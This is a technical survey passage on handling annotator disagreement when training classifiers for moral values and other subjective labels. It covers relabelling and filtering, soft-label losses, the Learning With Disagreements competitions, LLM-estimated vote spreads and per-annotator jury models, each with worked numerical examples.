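A developer who can afford some new annotations has to decide which items should get them. The table shows what we can infer from three votes on each of 1,000 tweets when the true base rate is 10% and each annotator has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

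| Votes for the label | Tweets | Tweets where it is truly present | Chance that it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| 2 of 3 | 63 | 38 | 61% |
| 1 of 3 | 228 | 10 | 4% |
| 0 of 3 | 657 | 1 | 0.1% |

When three annotators split, a single vote in favour is nearly always a false alarm, because tweets without the label outnumber those with it nine to one and produce most of the stray marks. If two vote in favour, the chance that the label is present is close to even. This doubt is specific to rare labels. With the same two votes and a base rate of 50%, that chance would be 93%.

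A fourth vote settles most of the narrow majorities. A positive vote raises the chance that the tweet is positive from 61% to about 93%, and a negative vote lowers it to 26%. Collecting one more vote for each of the 63 narrow majorities adds only 2% to the original 3,000 annotations, yet it cuts the number of wrong labels from about 36 to 21. A fourth vote can't change the label of a tweet with one positive vote, because even a positive vote raises the chance only to 26%. It would take two more positive votes to make the tweet more likely positive than not. Counting those follow-up votes, an extra annotation on a narrow majority prevents about 15 times as many errors as one on a tweet with a single positive vote.

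On these assumptions, extra labels should go to tweets with narrow positive majorities. The developer must also change the rule for counting votes. Because the MFTC counts ties as present, a tweet with two positive votes out of three would keep its label even if a fourth annotator rejected it, so the extra vote would correct nothing. It would also do harm on tweets with one positive vote out of three, where a second positive vote would create a tie and add a label that has only a 26% chance of being right.

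Rechecking only the positives also has a drawback, since it can remove positive labels but never add them. In the example, the share of positive labels that are correct rises from 78% to 96%, but the number of real cases with a positive label falls from 90 to 82. That works well for a researcher who wants a clean set of purity tweets, but poorly if the main complaint about the data is that annotators overlook purity.

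The advice also depends on how accurate the annotators are. A fourth vote produces a two-two tie when it goes against a narrow positive majority or supports a lone positive vote. With Skorski and Landowska's error rates for purity, and the base rate still at 10%, a tie means a 59% chance that purity is present, so it should count as positive. A fourth vote can then no longer overturn a narrow positive majority, but it can change the label of a tweet with one positive vote. Those tweets now contain 43% of the real cases, so the extra labels should go to them instead. If the true base rate is nearer 6%, roughly what these error rates imply for the MFTC, the chance that purity is present after a tie is 45%, and one more vote does little good on either kind of tweet.

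A developer therefore needs at least rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity before spending the money. Having several people thoroughly label a few hundred tweets would provide them, as long as the sample includes enough examples of the rare value.

### Removing the noisiest labels

Discarding doubtful labels is cheaper than buying new ones. Mokhberian and colleagues tested two ways to find doubtful labels, one that flags whole texts and one that flags individual judgements.

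Their measure for texts is entropy, which is high when the labels are spread over many categories:

entropy = −∑ P(*l*) ln P(*l*)

P(*l*) is label *l*'s share of the labels annotators gave the text. If everyone chose the same single label, the entropy is 0. The tweet about humility and compassion, with two votes for care and one for fairness, has an entropy of 0.64. Mokhberian and colleagues give the example of a tweet about Freddie Gray, who died after his arrest by Baltimore police. Harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral each got two votes, and authority and subversion got one each, for an entropy of 1.75.

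Entropy doesn't quite measure disagreement when annotators can choose several labels. If three annotators all marked both care and fairness, they would agree completely, but the entropy would be 0.69, slightly higher than for the two-to-one split. A filter based on entropy is therefore biased against texts that express more than one value.

For individual judgements, Mokhberian and colleagues use the silhouette coefficient, which compares a text with others that have the same label. A language model first converts every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each judgement, *a* is the text's average distance from all the texts with the label the annotator chose. The average distance from the texts of the nearest other label is *b*. The coefficient is

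(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score is negative when the text looks more like the examples of another label. For example, if the distances were 0.9 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the score would be −0.22, and the judgement would be a candidate for removal. The text can stay in the dataset if another annotator's judgement of it has a higher score.

Mokhberian and colleagues used each measure to remove growing shares of the data, then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict the label with the most votes. Because any filter also shrinks the dataset, they removed the same shares at random for comparison. They ran each experiment with five random seeds on the MFTC, the Reddit corpus and the Moral Foundations News Corpus, for which 557 people highlighted passages of news articles.

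Removing the judgements with the lowest silhouette coefficients improved macro F1 and accuracy on all three corpora, while random removal never improved the classifier. Removing high-entropy texts helped on the MFTC and made little or no difference on the Reddit corpus. It did not help on the news corpus because each annotator there looked for just one randomly assigned foundation. Many passages therefore have a single highlight and an entropy of 0, even if the highlight was a mistake. Where two highlights overlap, their labels may differ only because the annotators had different assignments.

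These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which removed hard cases from the test set too. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of undisputed texts and 50% of disputed ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. If a filter removes half of the disputed texts, accuracy rises to about 77% without any change in the classifier. Random removal would leave it at 70%, so the control rules out dataset size as an explanation for the gains, but not an easier test. The silhouette filter has a similar problem, because it keeps the labels that fit a language model's grouping of the texts, and those will be easier for another language model to predict.

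Mokhberian and colleagues also found that the model's confidence in the assigned labels during training rose after filtering. They read this as a sign that fewer of the remaining texts were mislabelled, since earlier work had linked low confidence to wrong labels. But we would also expect low confidence on texts that are correctly labelled and hard to classify.

Filtering by entropy can also make the rarest values even rarer in the dataset. In the MFTC, few of the tweets with purity or degradation as their majority label have an entropy of 0, whereas many nonmoral tweets do. In the worked example, 115 of the 1,000 tweets have a positive majority label, but only 52 of those are unanimous. Removing every disputed tweet would eliminate 55% of the positive labels and 26% of the negative ones, reducing the positive share of the dataset from 11.5% to 7.3%. Of the remaining positive labels, 98%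 would be correct, but they would be the most obvious cases, and the model would not be trained on the less obvious ones.

Mokhberian and colleagues report scores for each corpus as a whole, so a gain on common labels could hide a loss on purity. They warn that filtering could remove the judgements of particular groups of people, and suggest setting the amount to discard separately for each group. A developer could do the same for each value. A fairer test would filter only the training data, score every model on the same unfiltered test set and report results for each value separately.

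### Relabelling when one class is rare

Asking annotators to look again avoids discarding examples. Alshehri and colleagues tested how much this helps when one class is rare, using a task about relevance rather than values. Three students sorted about 1,000 article-comment pairs from each of five news outlets into four classes: the comment was relevant to the article, on a topic in the same category, about some of the same people or places, or irrelevant. The rare class was "relevant", which made up 3% to 15% of pairs in some of the datasets.

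The researchers identified the students' common mistakes, explained them in a meeting, and had the students relabel every pair they had disagreed on, without seeing their earlier answers. Agreement rose on all five datasets, but accuracy fell by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Keeping the original labels and using class weighting, which counts errors on rare labels more heavily in the training loss, raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

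| News outlet | Original labels | After relabelling | Original labels with class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 86.8% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Fox News | 91.5% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Daily Mail | 88.6% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| The Guardian | 90.5% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| MarketWatch | 91.3% | 88.4% | 92.5% |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that better labels alone will not overcome class imbalance, which is reasonable. They also conclude that relabelling was a misuse of resources in their case, but their own results for the Wall Street Journal cast doubt on this. With the original labels, "relevant" made up 6% of the pairs and the model failed to predict it. After relabelling, it made up 14%, and the model made correct predictions for it. For anyone who cared about the rare class, that would be the most useful result in the study, though it is not visible in the overall accuracy.

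The accuracy comparison is also doubtful, because Alshehri and colleagues seem to have tested each model on labels altered in the same way as its training labels. A model can score lower on relabelled data just because the new test is harder. If the relabelling correctly changed some easy "irrelevant" pairs to "relevant", accuracy could fall even as the model improved.

They also tried two ways to use disagreement that took less work. Giving disputed pairs less weight in training lowered accuracy on every dataset. So did weighting each student's vote by how much they said they knew about the topic, with a drop of almost 24 points on The Guardian's data. The formula may explain some of that drop. The classes had scores from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for relevant, and the researchers multiplied each score by a weight of 0.3, 0.6 or 1, depending on the student's knowledge, but then divided by the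 number of students instead of the total weight. If three students with a weight of 0.6 gave scores of 3, 3 and 2, the combined score would be 1.6 instead of 2.7. Comments were therefore scored as less relevant when the students knew less about the topic, so the result is little evidence of whether background knowledge is worth using.

The rise in agreement doesn't prove that the new labels were better, either. People who have just heard the same explanation of their mistakes will tend to agree more, whether or not the explanation is right. Like the MFTC's creators, Trager and colleagues wanted to keep pressure to agree from hiding real variation, so they told the Reddit corpus's annotators to avoid stereotypes that might raise agreement but keep their labels from reflecting their own beliefs.

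### Spending a budget when annotators disagree

Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which items people should label next. The developer trains a model on a small labelled set, uses it to pick the unlabelled items that seem most informative, has people label them, and repeats the process. These are usually the items the model is least certain about. Label errors on them are harmful because they have the most influence on the boundary the model learns between classes. Forhad and Shi (2026) found in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* that with a moderate number of wrong labels, active learning did worse than labelling items at random.

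Their remedy is to spend part of the budget on rechecking labels. At first the method mainly rechecks the labels of items near the model's decision boundary, and later it shifts towards labels that differ from those of similar items. They tested it on image datasets in which they had deliberately made 30% of the labels wrong. In the later rounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it found 43% of the wrong labels and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 16% and 88% when they chose the items to recheck at random. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, the advantage was minimal.

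In a more realistic test, the errors followed a pattern, such as a 7 labelled as a 1. Accuracy after 50 rounds was 84.9% with their method and 70.1% when the whole budget went on new images. The earlier *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023), which estimates when a second label is worth more than a new item, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from relabelling in general.

Forhad and Shi argue that asking the same annotator again is equivalent to asking several different ones, but this holds only if the mistakes are random. A tired annotator who overlooked a word may well notice it the second time. Someone who has misunderstood the definition of loyalty will probably repeat the mistake, so a second annotator is the safer choice for labels of values.

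Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) used real annotation errors instead of simulated ones in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. They paid nine or ten crowdworkers per dataset to classify 3,000 news articles by topic, 3,000 financial complaints by product and 3,000 film plots by genre. The workers' average accuracy ranged from 79% on the complaints to 56% on the film plots. The researchers then compared eight active learning methods with the same budget. Methods that collected several people's labels for an item tended to beat those that looked for the single best annotator, though no method was best on all three datasets.

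This supports spending money on repeated labels, but no method that looks for disagreement would flag the 89 of the 3,000 news articles on which all the annotators were wrong. The researchers could count these errors only because the datasets came with accepted answers, which a corpus of moral judgements doesn't have.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, object that relabelling methods treat all disagreement as error. They also consider the usual practice of selecting uncertain items for labelling unsuitable where people really differ. Suppose half of all readers see purity in a tweet and the model gives purity a probability of 0.5. The prediction already matches the readers, but the method selects the tweet for more labels because the model's uncertainty is at its maximum.

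Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative that Connor Baumler and colleagues proposed in 2023. The developer first trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree about each item, then buys labels where that prediction differs most from the main model's uncertainty. The evenly split tweet would have a low priority. A tweet would have a high priority if the model is uncertain about it but people find it obvious, or if the model is confident but people are likely to split.

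The method needs a starting set of items with several annotations each, and it works only as well as it predicts disagreement. For a value as rare as purity, that set would have to include enough purity tweets for the model to learn what people dispute about them. The method also assumes that disagreement between annotators reflects real differences of opinion. If half of them missed the purity in a tweet because they were tired, the method would treat the tweet as evenly split and would not have it checked again.

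## The case for training on the full spread of judgements

For many moral judgements, advocates of soft labels doubt the assumption behind relabelling and filtering, that each text has a right answer which some annotators missed. In their view, if a fifth of people see betrayal in a tweet about a senator who changed parties, a model should learn that proportion. A majority label discards it and records that the tweet contains no betrayal.

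Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, discuss an argument from Touché23-ValueEval whose author favours a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked this to universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties would solve problems better. Both readings are reasonable, and a vote between them would show only which one more annotators happened to think of. One use Homayounirad and colleagues have in mind is warning the moderator of a public debate that people will read an argument like this differently.

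### The soft-label loss

Suppose *k* of a text's *m* annotators marked a label, so the soft label is *q* = *k*/*m*, and the model gives the label a probability *p*. If a developer trains on each annotation separately, every annotator who marked the label contributes a cross-entropy loss of −ln *p*, and every other annotator contributes −ln(1 − *p*). The average over the *m* annotators is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

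This is the cross-entropy against the soft label. The two kinds of training therefore have the same loss and gradient, as long as each text has the same total weight. If the developer instead gives every annotation equal weight, a tweet with five annotators has more weight than a tweet with three.

The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score *s* is *p* − *q*, because the slope of the loss with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) and the slope of *p* with respect to *s* is *p*(1 − *p*). For example, two of three annotators labelled the tweet about humility and compassion as care. If the model starts at *p* = 0.5, the two votes for care each give a slope of −0.5 and the third vote gives +0.5. The average is −0.17, which matches *p* − *q* = 0.5 − 0.67, so training raises the score.

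Many researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Expanding the logarithms shows that this is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes, −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). The entropy doesn't contain *p*, so subtracting it doesn't affect training, but it makes the loss easier to read. A perfect match gives a KL divergence of 0, whereas the cross-entropy for the care tweet can't fall below 0.64. Falk and Lapesa compute the KL divergence for each value separately and average the results.

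### Values that only a minority sees

Suppose 20% of people would mark betrayal in each of a set of texts, and three people chosen at random label each one.

| Votes for betrayal | Share of the texts | Soft label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 51.2% | 0 | absent |
| 1 of 3 | 38.4% | 0.33 | absent |
| 2 of 3 | 9.6% | 0.67 | present |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 1 | present |

The majority label marks betrayal in 10.4% of the texts, while the soft labels average exactly 20%. More annotators would make the majority label a worse record of what people think. It would mark betrayal in 6% of the texts with five annotators per text and in 2% with nine, while the average soft label would stay at 20%.

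A model that can't tell these texts apart learns the average target, so it predicts 0.10 after training on majority labels and 0.20 after training on soft labels. Both predictions are below one half, so the advantage of soft labels disappears if the developer keeps only the final yes-or-no marks. A researcher who wants to know how often people see betrayal has to add up the probabilities rather than count the marks.

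### How many annotators a stable share needs

The same table shows the weakness of soft labels. With three votes, a soft label can take only four values, and none of them is 0.2. About half of the texts get no vote for betrayal, so they look the same as texts in which nobody would see it.

The standard error of a soft label, the typical distance between the observed share and the true share *q*, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*) with *m* annotators per item. For a true share of 20%, it is 23 percentage points with three annotators, 13 with ten and 6 with fifty. Reducing it to 5 points takes 64 annotators per item, far more than any of the value corpora have.

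A model can manage with fewer annotators because it learns from many texts, and random errors in their labels partly cancel out. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how many annotators a model needs. Kohli used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each judged by 100 people on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on soft labels from random subsets of the annotators and tested it against the judgements of all 100. A second experiment used 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

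Training on the full set of votes improved on training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each number of annotators achieved. "Match" is the KL divergence between the predictions and people's answers. "Ranking" is the correlation between the entropies of the predictions and of people's answers, which is high when the predictions are more spread out on items where people disagree more.

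| Annotators per item | Sentence pairs: match | Sentence pairs: ranking | Safety: match | Safety: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

According to Kohli, the two differ because the match depends mostly on the probability of the most popular answer, which can be estimated well from a few votes, while the ranking also depends on the less popular answers. For a rare value, the minority's share is usually what matters, so the slower column, the ranking, is the better guide.

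The entropy of three votes on an item had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The model trained on three votes per item reached a correlation of 0.57 on items it had never seen, so it must have averaged out some of the noise. These results may overstate how well the model does with few votes, though, because Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. The experiments also kept the number of items fixed, so they don't show whether a developer should buy more votes per item or more items.

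Label smoothing is an alternative that needs no extra annotations. It moves every majority label the same distance towards uncertainty. With three possible answers and a smoothing strength of 0.3, the majority answer always gets a target of 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each. Because every target is equally uncertain, the model can't learn which texts divide people. Smoothing improved the match, but it made the ranking no better than majority labels did (correlations of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.64 for soft labels from all 100 annotators).

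Developers can also pool votes across similar items. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (2020) builds on an earlier idea of treating items with similar labels as samples from a common source. The method sorts items into groups and gives each item its group's distribution of labels. Twenty similar tweets with three votes each supply 60 votes, which reduces the standard error for a 20% share from 23 percentage points to 5. With a single yes-or-no label, grouping by votes alone would only put the tweets with "no" votes together, so the groups should also reflect the tweets' content.

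Pooling can erase a rare value. If one of the twenty tweets expresses purity and gets three votes out of three, while the other nineteen get none, all twenty end up with a purity share of 5%.

Pseudo-counts, which are imaginary votes added to the real ones, can improve results when there are few annotators, but they can also overstate support for rare values. Kohli found that ten annotators per item achieved about 91% of the improvement in the match that all 100 achieved, and that adding one extra vote, split evenly among the answers, raised this to 99%. With three annotators per text, however, splitting one extra vote evenly between "present" and "absent" makes a value that 1% of annotators mark appear to have 13% support on average. Splitting the extra vote according to the base rate would keep the average right.

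### The Learning With Disagreements tasks

Researchers have compared methods for learning from disagreement in three public competitions called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). The first, in 2021, used six datasets of text and images, and only one of its tasks, humour detection, was subjective. The second covered only subjective tasks, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls combined labels "obviously inappropriate". Teams predicted judgements of misogyny, hate speech and offensive language.

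*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Task A was to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and Task B was to predict what each annotator chose. The four datasets covered sarcasm rated from 1 to 6, irony in nine languages, how close two questions are in meaning, rated from −5 to 5, and whether one sentence implies another.

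For irony and implication, the organisers scored the predicted shares by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. For the two scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the answers are, so predicting 4 when the annotators chose 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1. For Task B, they used the error rate for irony and implication and the average distance from the annotator's answer for the scales. Lower scores are better on all these measures. The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data.

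| Dataset | Annotators per item | Task A: best score | Task A: baseline | Task B: best score | Task B: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 4 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 2 to 21 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same question | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Implication | 1 to 6 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, which ranked first overall in both tasks, is a language model trained further on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then fine-tuned on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's answer, it used a prompt containing as many of that person's earlier answers as possible. DeMeVa, which came second, used ten examples per annotator. Both systems, and the third-placed twinhter, predicted individual answers first and used them to compute the share of annotators giving each answer. In tests of Opt-ICL, the earlier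 answers made a large difference, while annotators' demographic details made almost none.

twinhter, a smaller model based on BERT, had the lowest scores on the last two datasets in the table. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the top systems' success there partly to the explanations that annotators had written for their answers, which the systems used as input. An explanation can give away the answer, so the scores may not carry over to texts that nobody has explained. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

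Having few annotators per item limits what the scores can show. On the irony data, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" labels differed from the observed share by 21 percentage points on average. But if 30% of people find a reply ironic and five of them label it, even a prediction of exactly 30% will differ from the observed share by 17 points on average.

Manhattan distance would also be a poor choice for rare values, because predicting the median of the observed shares minimises it, while predicting the mean minimises cross-entropy. When 20% of people see a value and three people vote, the median share is 0. A model that predicts 0 is off by 0.200 on average, slightly less than the 0.205 for a model that correctly predicts 0.2.

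### Predicting disagreement from the text

A model can predict only whether annotators will disagree, instead of predicting the share. Homayounirad and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the eight most common values in Touché23-ValueEval, using the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. The direct method trains a classifier for each value to predict whether the four will disagree. The indirect method predicts each annotator's labels and checks whether the predictions differ.

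The direct method had an average F1 of 0.65 to 0.71 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama 3.1, a larger language model. The indirect method scored 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing.

A likely reason is that the indirect method turns each prediction into a yes or no before comparing them. If each annotator has a 20% chance of marking a value, the best single guess for each is "no", so the method predicts agreement, even though four such annotators would disagree 59% of the time. A soft-label model that predicted 0.2 would keep the information needed to calculate that rate.

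The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of positive cases, which was 0.53 here. The indirect models had a precision of 0.31 to 0.40, which would be worse than chance on the same mix of cases. But the mixes may have differed, because Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the classes only for the direct method, by paraphrasing examples of the rarer class. They also left out the rarer values, for which disagreement is hardest to learn.

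Simple features of a text explain only a little of the disagreement. Falk and Lapesa used measures such as length, readability, emotion and irony to predict how much annotators would disagree. These explained 18% of the variation in disagreement in the MFTC, 10% in the Reddit corpus and 3% in Touché23-ValueEval. Annotators disagreed more about longer and more complex texts. In the two moral-foundations corpora, they also disagreed more about ironic texts and less about stories. A measure of disagreement based on three votes varies a lot by chance, which no feature of the text could predict, so the low percentages don't mean that the rest is carelessness.

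### Language models as predictors of the spread

Language models are trained on a great deal of moral argument, so they might be able to estimate the spread of judgements without repeated annotation. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, and asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given.

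The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from the human share of "acceptable" verdicts by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of models from several companies differed by 22. Both did well where people agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gaps rose to about 34 and 30 points because the models kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable". Always predicting 50% would have been much more accurate on those dilemmas.

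Part of the problem is how the model is asked. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with asking the model directly what proportion of annotators would choose a label. The data covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On items that strongly divided annotators, the direct question gave the more accurate estimate in 98% of comparisons.

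Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than conventional models in only 18% of comparisons on these divided items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that it usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Larger models were usually better at predicting the majority label, but not much better on divided items. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

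Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on human vote shares. These were better than the best language model at identifying which hate-speech and emotion items divided people. On chatbot preferences, they had the smallest errors on divided items, but their predicted disagreement barely correlated with people's. Since the annotators' shares on those items all lay between one third and two thirds, a model could keep its errors small by predicting about 50% every time.

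*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) expresses the accuracy of a panel of LLM judges as a number of human votes. The expected squared error of a soft label from *m* random people is *J*/*m*, where *J* depends on how divided people are. Dividing *J* by the panel's squared error therefore gives the number of human votes that would be equally accurate. On three sets of language-inference items with 100 human labels each, a panel of 32 models was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 votes. On the toxicity of online comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 votes. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise the language-inference figures to no more than 4.0.

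That is close to the three annotators per text in most value corpora, and far cheaper. But the two sources of labels are not interchangeable for training, because errors from random human votes partly cancel out over many texts, while the new model would learn the same mistaken pattern everywhere from errors that the labelling models share.

The spread of a single model's answers is also a weak substitute for the spread of human judgements. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the model's spread had little or no correlation with human disagreement on two datasets of chatbot answers.

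Training models on the distribution of human answers may help. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tested this on political opinions and on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, and found that models generalised, though imperfectly, to new questions of the same kind. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose, rewarding a model when the probabilities it states match the annotators' votes. Both methods still need training items labelled by several people.

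### Do soft labels preserve mistakes?

When a text has a right answer, majority voting removes errors that soft labels keep, because soft labels count careless votes the same as considered ones. This matters most for rare values. The annotators in the earlier example mark a value in 80% of the texts that express it and 10% of those that don't. If 2% of texts express purity, the soft labels average 11.4%, and 86% of the marks behind them are mistakes. Majority voting labels 4.5% of texts as expressing purity, which is closer to the true rate.

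A developer can correct random errors of this kind if they know the error rates. The average share is 0.1 when the value is absent and 0.8 when it is present, so subtracting 0.1 from the overall average and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true rate of 2%. The correction fails when people really disagree. A share of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of people see purity in the text, or that nobody does and a fifth of the annotators marked it by mistake. Collecting more votes of the same kind would make the estimate of the share more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

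A model trained on soft labels appears to learn more than individual annotators' slips. When Kohli trained a model on soft labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested it against the other 20, its ranking of items by disagreement had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, compared with 0.43 after training on majority labels. One person's random slips can't help predict what other people will do, but the test doesn't rule out shared mistakes, such as those caused by a confusing sentence that misleads many readers.

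Ni and colleagues tried to exclude careless errors from their set of divided items by requiring at least two annotators to disagree with the majority. If each of five annotators has a 5% chance of mislabelling a text by mistake, 20% of undisputed texts will get exactly one dissenting vote, but only 2% will get two or more. This rule works for building a test set, but it would be a bad filter for training data on rare values. If a fifth of people see a value in a text, exactly one of five annotators will mark it 41% of the time, and two or more will mark it only 26% of the time.

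Asking annotators to justify their labels is a more direct way to separate real disagreement from mistakes. The implication data in the 2025 competition come from VariErr NLI, whose four annotators explained every label they gave and later judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A minority reading can be judged valid if the other annotators accept the reasoning, but a slip probably won't be. The competition used only the first round of labels, so systems also earned better scores for predicting mistakes.

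VariErr NLI needed 7,732 of these judgements for 1,933 explanations, but a developer could check only the marks for a rare value. In the MFTC, reviewing every purity mark once would add about 9% to the original number of annotations. The corrected shares could still be too low, because this check covers only positive marks.

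## The case for modelling annotators or groups separately

A soft label records how many people chose a label, but not who they were. Suppose 20% of the annotations on a certain kind of tweet mark betrayal. The same fifth of people might see betrayal in every such tweet, or everyone might see it in about one tweet in five. The soft labels average 0.2 either way. If the same people always mark betrayal, a model that also receives each annotator's identity can learn to predict a probability near 1 for them and near 0 for everyone else. If everyone marks it equally often, knowing the annotator's identity doesn't improve the model's predictions.

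The strongest argument for modelling annotators or groups separately is that people differ in lasting ways, because researchers can test this claim. Knowing who labelled a tweet can't help a model predict random slips. If it improves predictions on tweets the model has never seen, at least some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Those differences may be in values, but they may also be in habits, such as reading quickly or misunderstanding a definition.

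Combining annotators' labels can also give a model conflicting training examples, even when each annotator is consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but have different annotators. Most annotators of the first sentence find the phrase offensive, and most annotators of the second don't, so the majority labels record only the first as hate speech.

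For some decisions it also matters who objects. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online community for LGBTQ people, where a developer may want to give more weight to LGBTQ annotators. If a model predicts only that 40% of all annotators would call a comment toxic, the developer can't tell whether that 40% includes the people the comment targets.

### From separate models to a jury

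Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested three model designs that predict how each of 18 annotators would label a post and then take a majority vote. The annotators had labelled 27,665 posts from the social network Gab for hate speech, with at least three labelling nearly every post. One design, the ensemble, trains a separate copy of BERT for each annotator. The other two, the multi-label and multi-task models, each use one copy of BERT for all annotators, so that the predictions for each annotator benefit from everyone's labels, and add a small set of weights for each person.

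| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, trained on majority labels | 0.573 | not tested | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.535 | 0.609 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 0.569 | 0.607 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 0.595 | 0.632 | 22.3 |

The ensemble did worst at predicting majority labels, probably because many annotators had labelled too few posts to train a good model of their own. The multi-task model did best, but its lead over ordinary BERT is weak evidence for modelling annotators. With yes-or-no labels, the multi-task and multi-label designs are almost the same mathematically, since both score a post for each annotator with a weighted sum of BERT's output. Yet the gap between them is larger than the multi-task model's lead over ordinary BERT, so training details may matter as much as modelling annotators separately. The multi-task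 model also had a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for ordinary BERT, so it missed more of the posts the majority considered hateful.

The spread of the 18 predictions was a better guide to human disagreement than the ordinary model's confidence. But Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the multi-label and multi-task models, so a developer who only wants to know which texts will divide people doesn't need to know who the annotators are.

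Rare labels are a particular problem for these designs because each annotator's weights depend on that annotator's examples. In a second experiment, 82 people labelled Reddit posts for six emotions. Joy was the most common, at 4.0% of an average annotator's labels, and fear the rarest, at 1.6%. Someone with 1,000 annotations would have about 16 examples of fear, and 29 of the 82 had fewer than 1,000 annotations. Some had no positive examples of an emotion. The multi-task model beat ordinary BERT on only two of the six emotions. When the researchers kept only the people with more than 1,000 annotations, it scored higher on four, though the two models' ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

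Gordon and colleagues had even fewer labels per person. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from 0 to 4, and most rated only 20. They adapted a method websites use to recommend films. Their model combines numbers representing the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups, so it can rely on the groups when it has few of a person's ratings. On new comments, an ordinary model's predictions were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from differences between individuals that their demographic groups did not capture.

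The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws 100 juries that fit the description. It predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and returns the median of those averages.

### The annotator layer

Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to the MFTC. They train a separate model for each foundation and treat each annotation as a separate example, with a tweet, an annotator and a label (virtue, vice or absent). As before, BERT converts the tweet into a list of numbers, *h*. An "annotator layer" then adjusts the prediction for the annotator in one of two ways.

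The bias-only form calculates the same three scores for everyone and adds three numbers that belong to annotator *j*:

scores = *Wh* + *b* + *B*ⱼ

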